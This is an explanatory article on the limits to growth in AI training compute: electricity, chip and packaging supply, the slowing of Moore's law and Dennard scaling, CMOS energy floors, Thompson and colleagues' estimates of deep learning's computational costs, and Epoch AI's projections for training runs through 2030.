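# Physical limits to growth in AI computing power: electricity, chips and the slowing of Moore's law

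## Where growth in computing power comes from, and how Moore's law slowed

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved partly because developers have trained each generation with several times more computing power than the last. That growth takes chips, electricity and large buildings, and it has continued while chip technology has improved more slowly than it did in the twentieth century. Researchers disagree about how long it can last. In 2020, Neil Thompson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and co-authors argued that deep learning, the technique behind nearly all current AI, would run out of affordable computing power. In 2024, the research institute Epoch AI estimated that the computing power used for training could keep growing at close to its recent pace until 2030. Both arguments depend on where past growth came from and which parts of it can continue.

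### Measuring computation

The basic unit of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as an addition or multiplication. FLOP/s is the number of these operations per second. A language model consists of parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. Inference is running the trained model to answer requests.

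For language models a simple formula gives a close estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Processing one token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, one for a multiplication and one for an addition. Training also requires working out how each parameter should change, which takes about another 4 FLOP per parameter. Inference requires only the initial processing.

A developer with a fixed compute budget has to divide it between a larger model and more training text. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found that the two should grow in equal proportion, at roughly 20 tokens per parameter. This approach is called compute-optimal training, or the Chinchilla rule, after the model they built to test it. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, so its training compute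 was about 6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. It outperformed Gopher, a model four times as large that had used the same compute. Under the rule, a developer with a hundred times more compute should train a model ten times as large on ten times as much text.

Many developers now deliberately train models on more data than the Chinchilla rule recommends. Meta reportedly trained its Llama 3 70B model on 15 trillion tokens, which *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) puts at over ten times the Chinchilla amount. Training a model on ten times as much data takes ten times as much compute, but the model stays small and therefore cheap to run, which matters more once millions of people use it.

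### The sources of growth

The compute used in a training run equals the number of chips multiplied by each chip's peak FLOP/s, the length of the run, and the fraction of peak speed the chips reach in practice. Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B for 72 days on 16,000 H100s, Nvidia's leading AI processor at the time, each capable of about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. At full speed, the cluster would have done about 10²⁶ FLOP. It actually did 4 × 10²⁵, so the chips averaged around 40% of their peak speed.

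Epoch AI has split the growth since 2018 among these factors. Each year, the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.69, the speed of each chip by 1.41 and the length of runs by 1.53. Multiplied together, these give a little less than the 4.2-fold growth that Epoch measures directly, because each factor comes from a somewhat different set of models. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for about 40% of the growth, longer runs for a third and faster chips for the rest. The fraction of peak speed that chips reach may also have risen slightly, but Epoch had figures for only 22 models.

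Lower numerical precision is one way to make chips faster. A computer can store a number in 32, 16, 8 or even 4 binary digits (bits). Using fewer bits means more rounding, which neural networks tolerate better than most programs do. An H100 does about twice as many operations per second with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. Rahman's *The computational performance of machine learning hardware has doubled every 2.3 years* found that AI chips still sped up by 36% a year with precision held at 16 bits. New number formats therefore added to the gains from more transistors and from designs made for AI.

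Longer training runs will probably be the first source of growth in computing power to run out. A developer who trains for too long finishes behind a rival who started later with better chips and better methods. Better methods raise algorithmic efficiency, which means that a model needs less training compute to reach a given level of ability. Epoch AI's measure of algorithmic efficiency includes improvements in both algorithms and data. Epoch AI estimates that the longest worthwhile run is about nine months, assuming that algorithmic efficiency improves about threefold a year and hardware performance per dollar improves by 35% a year. Training runs for the largest language models would reach that length around May 2027. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates faster gains in algorithmic efficiency, which would make the longest worthwhile run shorter.

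Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* estimated, as of November 2026, that the training compute of leading language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020. Companies rarely publish how much compute they use, so many of the data points are outside estimates, and some are too high. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP and that public estimates had typically been too high. That figure includes the later stages of training, according to a clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong by backslashN (2026) in *backslashN's Shortform*. The largest models may have used more, since the figure covers only "most" of the models.

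### The effect on electricity

Power demand grows more slowly than compute, because newer chips do more operations per unit of energy and because a longer run spreads its energy use over more days. In 2024 Epoch AI had compute growing 4 times a year, FLOP/s per watt 1.28 times and run length 1.2 times. The power that the largest run draws therefore grows each year by a factor of

4 ÷ (1.28 × 1.2) ≈ 2.6

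The cluster that trained Llama 3.1 needed 27 megawatts, or 1,700 watts for each H100. The H100 itself accounts for 700 of those watts, and the rest goes to networking, other processors, cooling and power distribution. If the power needed grows 2.6-fold a year, it will rise from 27 megawatts to a gigawatt, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, in under four years. Switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training roughly halves the power needed, but only once, so it delays that point by about nine months.

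If training runs stop getting longer, power has to grow faster to deliver the same growth in compute. In 2025 Epoch AI, working with the Electric Power Research Institute, expected run length to grow by only 10–20% a year and power demand to grow 2.2 to 2.9 times a year. According to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*, the record power capacity at a single AI data centre has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. That is about 2.3 times a year, within the forecast range.

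### Four trends that share one name

People use "Moore's law" for at least four different trends, and they slowed at different times or, in one case, hardly at all.

Moore's law proper is the trend for the number of transistors on a chip, the tiny switches it is made of, to double about every two years. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *There’s plenty of room at the Top*, credited this trend with an immense contribution to computer performance, but wrote that silicon transistors could not get much smaller. One sign of trouble they gave, according to PC Gamer's *Life after Moore's Law*, was that Intel had relied on the same 14-nanometre technology since 2014. Shalf (2020), in *The future of computing beyond Moore’s Law*, expected the trend to flatten by 2025, as critical features came down to a dozen or fewer silicon atoms across and factories became more expensive.

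That forecast was roughly right about the direction and too abrupt about the timing, since manufacturers still bring out denser generations. But a 2022 industry roadmap had the spacing between transistor gates falling only from 48 to 38 nanometres by 2037. Doubling density by shrinking alone would take a larger reduction than that every two years. (Names such as "3 nm" no longer describe any such spacing.)

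Under Dennard scaling, a rule from 1974, shrinking transistors makes a chip faster without making it hotter. The power a transistor uses is proportional to its capacitance (the charge it holds per volt) times the square of the voltage times the clock frequency. If a new generation shrinks every dimension to 0.7 of its former size, twice as many transistors fit in the same area, capacitance and voltage both fall to 0.7 of their former values, and the clock can run 1/0.7 times as fast. Each transistor then uses 0.7 × 0.7² × (1/0.7) ≈ 0.5 of its former power, so twice as many transistors use about the same total power.

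The rule failed between about 2004 and 2007 because voltage stopped falling. The blog Shape of Code (2026) attributes this to manufacturers' difficulty going below 1 volt and to current leaking through the gate's insulating layer once it was less than about seven atoms thick. With voltage fixed, shrinking transistors by the same amount no longer reduced the power each one used, so doubling their number doubled the heat. Clock speeds stopped rising, and manufacturers began putting several processors on one chip.

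FLOP/s per watt kept improving after that, but more slowly. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) cites a doubling every 1.5 years between 1946 and 2000 and every 2.7 years since. *Predictive first-principles simulations for co-designing next-generation energy-efficient AI systems* (2026) explains that each new generation still lowers the energy needed to switch a transistor, because capacitance falls even though voltage barely does. The best AI chips have improved faster than the general trend, by 40% a year, or a doubling every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

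Growth in FLOP/s per dollar shows little sign of slowing for AI chips. Epoch AI found that the performance an average dollar bought rose by 49% a year from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. Nvidia's GB300 of 2025 costs 5.5 times as much as its P100 of 2016 and delivers about 200 times the performance, or 37 times as much per dollar, which is also growth of about 49% a year. Epoch's measure multiplies operations by the number of bits in each, so doing twice as many operations with half the bits does not count as progress. Because these figures are based on prices, they depend on Nvidia's profit margin as well as on the technology.

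### Why AI chips kept improving

A general-purpose processor uses much of its circuitry to control which instructions run next. A graphics processing unit (GPU) shares that control circuitry among many arithmetic units. AI chips go further, with circuits built specifically for matrix multiplication, which makes up most of a neural network's computation. Shalf argues that such specialisation used to be a poor investment because ordinary processors improved so quickly that custom designs had trouble competing. It became worthwhile once that improvement slowed.

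Lowering precision saves a disproportionate number of transistors, because a multiplier circuit grows with roughly the square of the number of bits. Ho and colleagues estimate about 300 transistors for a 4-bit multiplier and 4,800 for a 16-bit one. Chip makers also use advanced packaging, which joins processor and memory into one unit and lets several pieces of silicon work as a single chip. Blackwell processors combine two large pieces this way. This raises FLOP/s per chip without better transistors, but the bigger package draws more power. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) describes an overall shift in which growth depends less on better transistors and more on precision, memory and system design.

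Specialised chips gain efficiency by removing overhead, so the amount of overhead limits the gains. Ho and colleagues divide the H100's 80 billion transistors by its 16-bit operations per clock cycle and get about 148,000 transistors per operation. Even if only a third of them serve 16-bit arithmetic, that is some ten times the 4,800 in a bare multiplier. A perfect design could gain that factor of ten only once, and the chip would do almost nothing except 16-bit arithmetic. Shalf called the GPU's advantage a "one-time jump" because overhead can't be removed twice. More efficient arithmetic also doesn't reduce the power used by memory, which is around half the total in an ordinary processor according to *Dark Memory and Accelerator-Rich System Optimization in the Dark Silicon Era* (2016). *Energy Efficient Computing Systems* (2020) reports that Fuchs and Wentzlaff call the end point an "accelerator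 wall", because specialised designs make better use of a given number of transistors and their returns diminish when that number stops growing.

Developers can halve numerical precision only four times, from 16 bits to 1, and they have already begun to use the first two halvings, to 8 and 4 bits.

### The floor on energy per operation

Nearly all current chips use a transistor technology known as CMOS. Ho and colleagues estimated how efficient it could ever become by adding up two costs, the energy to switch transistors and the energy to charge the wires between them:

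energy per FLOP = (energy per switch × number of switches) + (capacitance per metre × wire length × number of wires × voltage²)

The first term starts from Landauer's principle, under which erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat. Switching reliably takes ten to several hundred times that much energy. For the second term, they assumed voltages between 0.1 and 0.6 volts, against roughly 0.7 today. They also allowed for wires with up to ten times less capacitance per metre, though this has hardly changed in fifteen years. They then drew random values for each input from its plausible range.

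The central estimate of the limit was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ 4-bit operations per joule, equivalent to about 2.9 × 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations. The H100 performs 1.4 × 10¹² 16-bit operations per joule, which leaves room for a 200-fold improvement. One standard deviation of uncertainty is a factor of five, so the room could easily be 40-fold or 1,000-fold. At gains of 28–40% a year, a 200-fold improvement would take 16 to 22 years from the H100's introduction in 2022.

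*Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the minimum energy for CMOS chips higher, at around 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per operation, which is only about seven times better than the H100. That figure is close to the 150 femtojoules that Ho and colleagues list for 16-bit arithmetic in existing chips, so it seems to reflect current engineering more than a physical limit. Ho and colleagues' own estimate is probably too optimistic in another respect. It counts short wires inside the arithmetic unit, but fetching one 16-bit number from separate memory chips now takes about 80 picojoules, some 500 times as much energy as the arithmetic itself.

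The estimate also leaves out technologies that might get below the floor: analog and optical computing, designs that calculate inside the memory, and reversible circuits that recover energy instead of releasing it as heat. Shalf estimates that a new device takes about ten years to go from basic physics to mainstream use, so these technologies are unlikely to matter much before the mid-2030s.

### Physics, building time and money

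An energy floor is a physical limit that no amount of spending can lower while the technology stays the same. Other constraints on AI computing depend on how fast factories can make chips and crews can build data centres. A gigawatt data centre takes about two years to build, according to Epoch AI, and the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year while chip output grows 2.5-fold, each year's largest run will need twice the share of new chips that the previous year's did, which cannot continue for long.

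Money limits growth mainly through the price of chips. Ho and colleagues calculated that an H100 costing $30,000 would use about $3,000 of electricity in five years, so a developer who can afford the processor can usually afford to run it, provided the site has the power. Epoch estimates that the cost of training grows by a factor of 3.5 each year. Combined with the 49% annual gain in performance per dollar, that gives roughly the fivefold annual growth in compute, so about three quarters of the growth, in logarithmic terms, has come from spending more. On that trend, a developer who spends $1 billion on a training run today would spend about $150 billion on one four years later.

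## Thompson's argument that deep learning would run out of computing power

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues argued that deep learning improves only with steep increases in computing power, and that hardware no longer gets cheaper fast enough to supply them. Costs would rise until researchers either found methods that need less computation or stopped making progress. They revised the paper in 2022, with more data and less extreme projections.

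The argument is about performance on fixed tests, mainly ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a model must sort into 1,000 categories. Performance here means one divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles performance.

### Why compute grows faster than performance

According to statistical learning theory, a model's average prediction error generally falls no faster than 1/√n, where n is the number of training examples. Halving the error then takes at least four times as many examples. Thompson and colleagues add that deep learning benefits from having more parameters than training examples, which researchers call overparameterisation. If developers keep to that, the number of parameters has to grow along with the data:

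examples ∝ performance²

parameters ∝ examples

compute ∝ parameters × examples ∝ performance⁴

Halving the error therefore takes at least 4 × 4 = 16 times the compute. Compute also grows with the square of the amount of data for language models that follow the Chinchilla rule, even though they are not overparameterised in this sense.

The 2020 version uses a simulation to explain why anyone would choose a model that needs so much computation. In the simulation, only ten of 1,000 possible factors affected the outcome. A model containing exactly those ten needed 15 observations to reach a given accuracy, while a flexible model containing all 1,000 needed 1,500. Regularisation, a penalty for using unnecessary factors, cut this to 175 but reduced computation by much less. A model with nine correct factors and one wrong one learned quickly and then stopped improving. Thompson and colleagues compare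 deep learning to the flexible, regularised model, which keeps improving after a hand-built one has levelled off but needs far more computation.

### The evidence from published models

For the 2022 version the authors found 1,527 papers, most of which said little about computation. Their main regression uses 80 ImageNet models and fits a straight line to the logarithms:

log(1/error) = α + β × log(compute)

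The slope β was 0.082, so compute grew as roughly the 12th power of performance (1/0.082 ≈ 12), compared with the fourth power in theory. The 95% confidence interval for the exponent runs from 10.6 to 14.1, so halving the error took between about 1,500 and 17,500 times as much compute. Differences in compute accounted for 71% of the variation in the logarithm of the error.

Some of that improvement came from better methods, which arrived in the same years as bigger budgets. When Thompson and colleagues added the year to the regression, the exponent rose to 15.5, because the regression no longer attributed those gains to compute. Each tenfold increase in compute lowered the base-10 logarithm of the error by 0.065, and each year lowered it by 0.022, so three years of better methods reduced the error about as much as ten times the compute. A separate regression for the most efficient 10% of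 models gave an exponent of 11.9, so inefficient models do not explain the result.

On other tests, too few papers reported the number of operations, so Thompson's team multiplied the number of processors by their speed and the training time. This gave exponents of 10.8 for ImageNet (104 models), 16.0 for finding objects in the photographs of MS COCO (20 models), 10.5 for answering the questions in SQuAD (12 models) and 37.2 for picking out names in the CoNLL 2003 texts (12 models). The interval for CoNLL runs from 20 to 200. Cutting its error from 5.4% to 2% would take about 10¹⁶ times the compute with an exponent of 37, but less than 10⁹ times with an exponent of 20. Twelve models are too few to support a projection from 5.4% to 2%.

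### From exponents to costs

For decades, hardware improved about as fast as neural networks grew, roughly 50,000-fold in all, so the cost of running the largest networks stayed roughly level. Between 2012 and 2019, however, the compute used in the largest models grew about tenfold a year, while the switch to GPUs provided a speed-up of only about 35-fold in total. Much of the remaining growth came from running more chips for longer. In 2012 AlexNet, the first deep learning system to win the ImageNet competition, trained on two GPUs for five or six days. A leading image model of 2020 used 2,048 cores of Google's TPU chips for 11 days. Doubling the number of chips roughly doubles the cost, so with Moore's law slowing, Thompson and his co-authors expected costs to grow at about the same rate as compute.

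The best ImageNet error in the 2022 version was 9%. Reaching 5% means raising performance by a factor of 9/5 = 1.8. With the hardware-based exponent of 10.8, the extra compute needed is

1.8^10.8 ≈ 570

Thompson and colleagues estimate that cutting the error rate from 9% to 5% would take 567 times as much computing power, though the exponent of 12.1 from the main regression would give about 1,200. They estimate that the model with 9% error took around 10²³ FLOP and $1 million, so 5% would take about 10²⁶ FLOP and $1 billion. An error rate of 1% would take 10³³ FLOP and $10 quadrillion. They also fitted a curve in which compute grows exponentially with performance, which puts the cost of reaching even 5% at $100 trillion.

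The authors did not expect anyone to reach these targets just by using more computing power, because the costs would be prohibitive. They meant the projections to show how much more efficient hardware and algorithms would have to become. At their estimated rate of algorithmic progress, tenfold every three years, a 567-fold gain would take about eight years, until around 2030. However, that calculation mixes two regressions. The exponent that belongs with the time trend is 15.5, which raises the factor to 1.8^15.5 ≈ 9,000 and the wait to about twelve years.

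Thompson and his co-authors doubted that better algorithms would solve the problem. In the 2020 version of the paper, they suggested that such algorithms might help ordinary models more than the best ones, or might take more computing power to find. Techniques for compressing networks had cut computation by factors of two to eight, but often only for inference, and they did not think combining the known techniques would be enough. Lowering the exponent would help far more. At its theoretical minimum of four, cutting the error rate from 9% to 5% would take only about ten times the computing power.

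### What changed between 2020 and 2022

| | 2020 version | 2022 version |
|---|---|---|
| Papers found | 1,058 | 1,527 |
| ImageNet exponent, from operations | 9 (7 to 13.9) | 12.1 (10.6 to 14.1) |
| ImageNet exponent, from hardware | about 14 | 10.8 |
| Object detection exponent, from hardware | about 50 | 16.0 |
| Best ImageNet error | 11.5% | 9% |
| Extra compute for 5% error | about 100,000 times | 567 times |
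| Total compute for 5% error | 10²⁸ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Cost of 5% error | $100 billion | $1 billion |

The exponents of 9 and 12.1 are not quite comparable, because the earlier one is based on operations in a single pass through the network and the later one on all operations in training. The projections use the hardware-based exponents, which fell. Starting from an error rate of 9% instead of 11.5% lowers the projected increase in compute from about 100,000-fold to 3,700-fold, and the smaller exponent lowers it further to 567-fold.

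Object detection offers a test of the method, and the 2020 estimate failed it. The best error rate at the time was 46.7%, and an exponent of 50 implied that reaching 38.7% would take about 12,000 times as much compute. The 2022 version lists 38.7% as already achieved, at an estimated 10²² FLOP, less than the 10²³ FLOP the 2020 version gave for 46.7%. The projected cost of reaching 30% fell from $1 quadrillion to $1 million between the two versions. Most of that drop came from revising the exponent, which Thompson and his colleagues had estimated from very few models.

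### Scaling up and scaling down

One critic objected in 2020 that the paper relied on scattered results from the literature and ignored a large body of controlled experiments. In those experiments, researchers train the same design at many sizes and directly measure the effect of more compute.

In the 2022 version, Thompson and colleagues respond by arguing that a controlled experiment covers only the designs its researchers chose to build, whereas results from the whole field include everyone's innovations. They also warn that a design can appear to benefit greatly from compute because its small versions are poor. In their extreme example, a model that became useless if its training used one FLOP less would seem to scale extremely well. They call this kind of measurement "scaling down", and contrast it with "scaling up", which tracks improvements on the best existing results.

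NASNet, a family of image models, had a reported exponent of only 5.3. If that had held at larger sizes, a NASNet with as much compute as one of the largest vision models would have had an error of 6.85%, more than two percentage points better than the record, but nobody had reported such a model. EfficientNet, a family close to the best available at most sizes, had an exponent of 12.3, almost the same as the field's.

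This is a good reply to anyone who would extrapolate from NASNet, but part of the objection remains. Unlike a controlled experiment, results from the whole field cannot cleanly separate the effect of compute from that of everything else that improved in the same years, as the jump from 12.1 to 15.5 shows. Both approaches do show diminishing returns that roughly follow a power law. Thompson and colleagues note that their results broadly match a 2020 study of language models led by Jared Kaplan, and *Scaling Laws for Robust Comparison of Open Foundation Language-Vision Models and Datasets* (2025) still uses a power law for ImageNet error.

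### ImageNet since 2022

The ImageNet record has barely changed. Google's CoCa model reached 91.0% accuracy in May 2022 and still led the leaderboard in CodeSOTA's *The Benchmark that Changed Everything* in June 2026. OpenCodePapers' *image classification on imagenet* also lists CoCa at 91.0%. The error is therefore still about 9%, and the 5% target has not been met.

The main obstacle is that many of the test's labels are wrong. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled all 50,000 validation images, which are used for scoring, and found that about 12% of the original labels were incorrect. A third of the images showed objects from several categories, and 3.8% showed objects from none of the test's 1,000 categories. A classifier that always named an object in the picture would therefore have an error of at least 12% on the original labels, which is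 worse than CoCa's. A shortage of computing power is probably not the obstacle, since on CodeSOTA's list a model with 22 billion parameters scores 89.5%, while EVA-02, with 304 million, scores 90.0%.

Models can beat that figure only by reproducing some of the mistakes, which they presumably learn from similar ones in the training images. Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested EVA-02 on 625 of the categories. It scored 90.1% on the original labels and 90.0% on the corrected ones, but only 84.4% of its answers were right under both. So on nearly 6% of the images, its answer matched the original label but was wrong under the corrected ones.

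The problem is worse for the 1% target, which allows 500 errors. *Hard or Mislabeled* (Guo, 2026) found 1,892 images that all 66 conventionally trained classifiers got wrong. Of those with a clear verdict from the relabelling, 61%, or about 1,100 images, had a wrong label. A model with 1% error would have to match the wrong label on at least 600 of these images, which none of the 66 classifiers did. A model might learn to do that with more computing power, but this would not make it any better at recognising objects.

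Wrong labels also distort the exponent. *Scaling Vision Transformers* (2021) found that ImageNet error follows a power law over more than two orders of magnitude of compute and then levels off above zero. Its formula adds a constant c for the error that remains however large the model:

error = a × (compute + d)^(−b) + c

(The constant d adjusts the curve for very small models.) Thompson and colleagues' regression has no constant for errors that more compute can't remove, such as those caused by bad labels. Suppose bad labels caused 6 of the 9 percentage points of error. Going from 9% to 7.5% would then halve the model's own mistakes, but the error used in the regression would fall by only a sixth, so compute would seem to achieve less than it did. Thompson and colleagues could have allowed for this in 2022, since *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*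 (2021) had already estimated that at least 6% of the validation labels were wrong, more than the 5% target.

### The price of 10²⁶ FLOP

The $1 billion estimate for 10²⁶ FLOP is already out of date. Thompson and colleagues based it on 2022 prices for the V100, an Nvidia processor two generations older than the H100, and rounded to the nearest power of ten. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed does about 6 × 10²² FLOP over a five-year working life. By Ho and colleagues' figures, that costs $33,000, including electricity. At that rate, 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 1,600 H100s five years and cost around $50 million, or less on newer chips. Networking, buildings and staff would add to this, but they would have to raise the $50 million twentyfold to reach $1 billion.

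Developers also spent far more on a single model than the 2022 version's $1 million. By 2024, Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B with about 40% of the compute projected for 5% error on ImageNet. Thompson and his coauthors had expected rising costs to force a choice between new methods and stagnation. Instead, for several years, companies paid for more chips while also improving their methods.

They spent that money mostly on generative language models. Thompson and colleagues excluded generative models of language and audio because they analysed only tests with exact right and wrong answers, for which they could measure error rates precisely. The exclusion affects their judgement that the costs would be prohibitive more than it affects the shape of the curve, since language models also show diminishing returns to compute. Few organisations would pay $1 billion to lower the error on one image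 test from 9% to 5%, but a company that trains a general language model can recover the cost from everything its customers use the model for.

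## Epoch's estimate of how far training could grow by 2030

Thompson and colleagues asked what better test scores would cost. In *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?* (2024), Epoch AI asked whether it was technically feasible for the compute of the largest training runs to keep growing about fourfold a year until 2030. The largest runs of 2024 used about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Six more years of growth at that rate would give

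5 × 10²⁵ × 4⁶ ≈ 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP

Epoch concluded that a training run of this size would probably be feasible. It would use 10,000 times as much compute as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, which had used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2 in 2019. The chips for a three-month run would cost around $200 billion, and Epoch did not try to determine whether anyone would pay that.

Epoch considered four constraints separately and estimated the largest training run that each would allow in 2030. It measured chips in H100-equivalents, meaning the number of H100s with the same total FLOP/s. The ranges are 80% confidence intervals.

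| Constraint | Supply for one training run | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 2 to 45 GW, from linked sites | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency (unavoidable delays) | two to nine months of training | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Three of the four ranges start below 2 × 10²⁹, so that figure is a central estimate, not a safe minimum. At the low end of the electricity range, the largest run would be a tenth of that size.

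### Electricity

A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP takes 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 3.1 405B, whose training cluster needed 27 megawatts, but Epoch expected the power needed to grow far less. By 2030, chips would do four times as many operations per joule, 8-bit arithmetic would double that, and runs would last three times as long:

27 MW × 5,000 ÷ (4 × 2 × 3) ≈ 6 GW

US data centres together drew a little over 20 GW on average in 2024. A large aluminium smelter, among the most power-hungry types of industrial site, needs about 1 GW. The estimate of the training run's power needs depends a good deal on the assumption that runs will get longer. If run length grew by only 10% a year, the low end of Epoch's own later forecast, the same run would need about 9.5 GW.

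Epoch thought a single campus could have 1 to 5 GW of power by 2030. Amazon already had a contract for up to 960 MW from a nuclear plant next to its campus in Pennsylvania, and Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly planning a campus of up to 5 GW. The chief executive of NextEra, the largest US utility company, said there were sites for 1 GW but a 5 GW site would be difficult to find. A training run using 5 GW would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 100 days, it would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

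A developer can get more power by linking several sites. Training proceeds in batches, groups of tokens that the chips process before updating the model's parameters. Data centres can split a batch between them and exchange results once at the end. Epoch calculated that signals would take only 0.11 seconds per batch to travel around an 11,000-kilometre loop of fibre. Moving the data would take longer, about five seconds for a model with 16 trillion parameters if each site had one 2024 network switch, which would limit the run to 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP. Companies can raise that limit by installing more switches and fibre, for a small fraction of what the chips cost.

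To estimate how much power linked sites could have, Epoch started with the 40 GW capacity of all US data centres. At 15% growth a year, this would reach 90 GW by 2030. Uses other than AI would take 60 GW, leaving 30 GW for AI. If one company had a third of that and used 80% of its share for a single training run, the run would have 8 GW.

This calculation is very sensitive to how fast total capacity grows, because only what other uses leave over is available for AI. At 10% growth a year, about 11 GW would remain for AI, and at 20%, nearly 60 GW would. That helps explain why Epoch's range for one training run is so wide, from 2 to 45 GW.

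Developers could also pay for new power stations. Gas and solar plants take less than two years to build, and Epoch estimated that powering the chips would cost about 40% as much as the chips by 2030. But new plants in the United States were waiting an average of five years to be connected to the grid. Transmission lines take about ten years to complete, partly because of political opposition, and transformers, which change the voltage, can take up to two years to arrive. Epoch therefore assumed that supply would not grow faster than utilities and independent analysts were forecasting.

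A year later, *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) wrote with Epoch, put the power for the largest runs at 100 to 150 megawatts, rising to 1–2 GW by 2028. For 2030, Epoch AI gives a range of 4 to 16 GW. This range includes the earlier figure of 6 GW, but that is weak confirmation, because the forecast extends trends in demand without modelling in detail whether the grid could meet them. Sixteen gigawatts would be more than three times the largest campus that Epoch had thought likely. The forecast for total AI power in the United States was also higher, at over 50 GW by 2030.

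Construction has kept up so far. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) lists Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses, as the largest AI data centre in November 2026, with about 1,037 megawatts for computing equipment alone. SpaceX's Colossus 2 had 946 megawatts and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, had 824. A single campus has therefore reached the low end of Epoch's range about four years early. If the capacity of the largest site keeps growing 2.3-fold a year, it will pass 5 GW in late 2028.

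### Chips

An AI chip combines a processor, cut from a silicon wafer, with several stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which feeds the processor data quickly. A step called packaging joins them. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, also packages them, mostly with a process called CoWoS.

Packaging and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) limited the supply of AI chips in 2024 much more than wafers did. One wafer yields about 28 H100s, so the 2 million H100s that analysts expected that year needed some 71,000 wafers, around 5% of TSMC's capacity for that generation of chips. But TSMC could package only about 15,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023. It was trying to more than double that within a year, which required complex equipment from many suppliers and specially trained staff. Memory makers had already sold nearly all their HBM until 2026. Epoch therefore expected the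 number of AI chips to grow as fast as packaging and HBM production, by 30% to 100% a year.

From this Epoch reached a median of 100 million H100-equivalents for a single training run. A simplified calculation gives a similar number. If the number of chips grows by 65% a year, the middle of the range, and each new chip is 44% faster than the previous year's, the computing power sold grows by a factor of

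1.65 × 1.44 ≈ 2.4 per year

Starting from 2 million H100s in 2024, manufacturers would have sold about 260 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2029 and 620 million by the end of 2030. Epoch assumed that the developer with the most AI chips would own a third of the total and use 80% of its share for one training run, or 26% of all chips. That run would use between 70 and 160 million H100-equivalents.

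With 100 million H100-equivalents, a developer could do a training run of 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP needs only about 16 million of them for six months, so Epoch expected electricity to become the limit before chips did.

Output has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, almost exactly the rate in this calculation and down from roughly sixfold in 2023, according to Epoch AI. Some signs of a further slowdown are not statistically significant and may reflect a pause before Nvidia's next generation of chips. But Epoch AI counts 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025, about three times the 6.8 million that the growth path above gives for 2024 and 2025.

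The assumption that one developer could use 26% of the world's AI chips looks too high. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of AI computing power in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That count excludes Google, whose large holdings were the basis for the assumption. Still, a developer could manage with a much smaller share, because 16 million chips is 6% of the 260 million that manufacturers would have sold by the end of 2029.

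Wafers are now scarce too. In January 2026, TSMC's management said AI was limited mainly by TSMC's wafer supply rather than by electricity, because the big cloud companies had started planning their power supply five or six years earlier (call summarised in StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*). By July, both advanced wafers and CoWoS packaging were short (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's AI bottleneck spills demand across the semiconductor supply chain*).

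In October, TSMC said that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for data-centre construction, electricity and its customers' finances, and that supply would be even tighter in 2027. *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박* (박, 2026) reports that the company had sent a team to the United States to check on power and building work. Chip shares were falling that day, and TSMC had reason to reassure investors. But it would also lose a great deal of money if it built factories for chips that its customers could not power.

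Epoch had expected AI chips to take about a fifth of TSMC's most advanced wafers. In the third quarter of 2026, high-performance computing, the category that includes AI chips, brought in 68% of TSMC's revenue, according to *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产* (郑, 2026). Share of revenue overstates share of wafers if AI chips are more profitable, but AI demand is clearly no longer a small addition to demand from phones.

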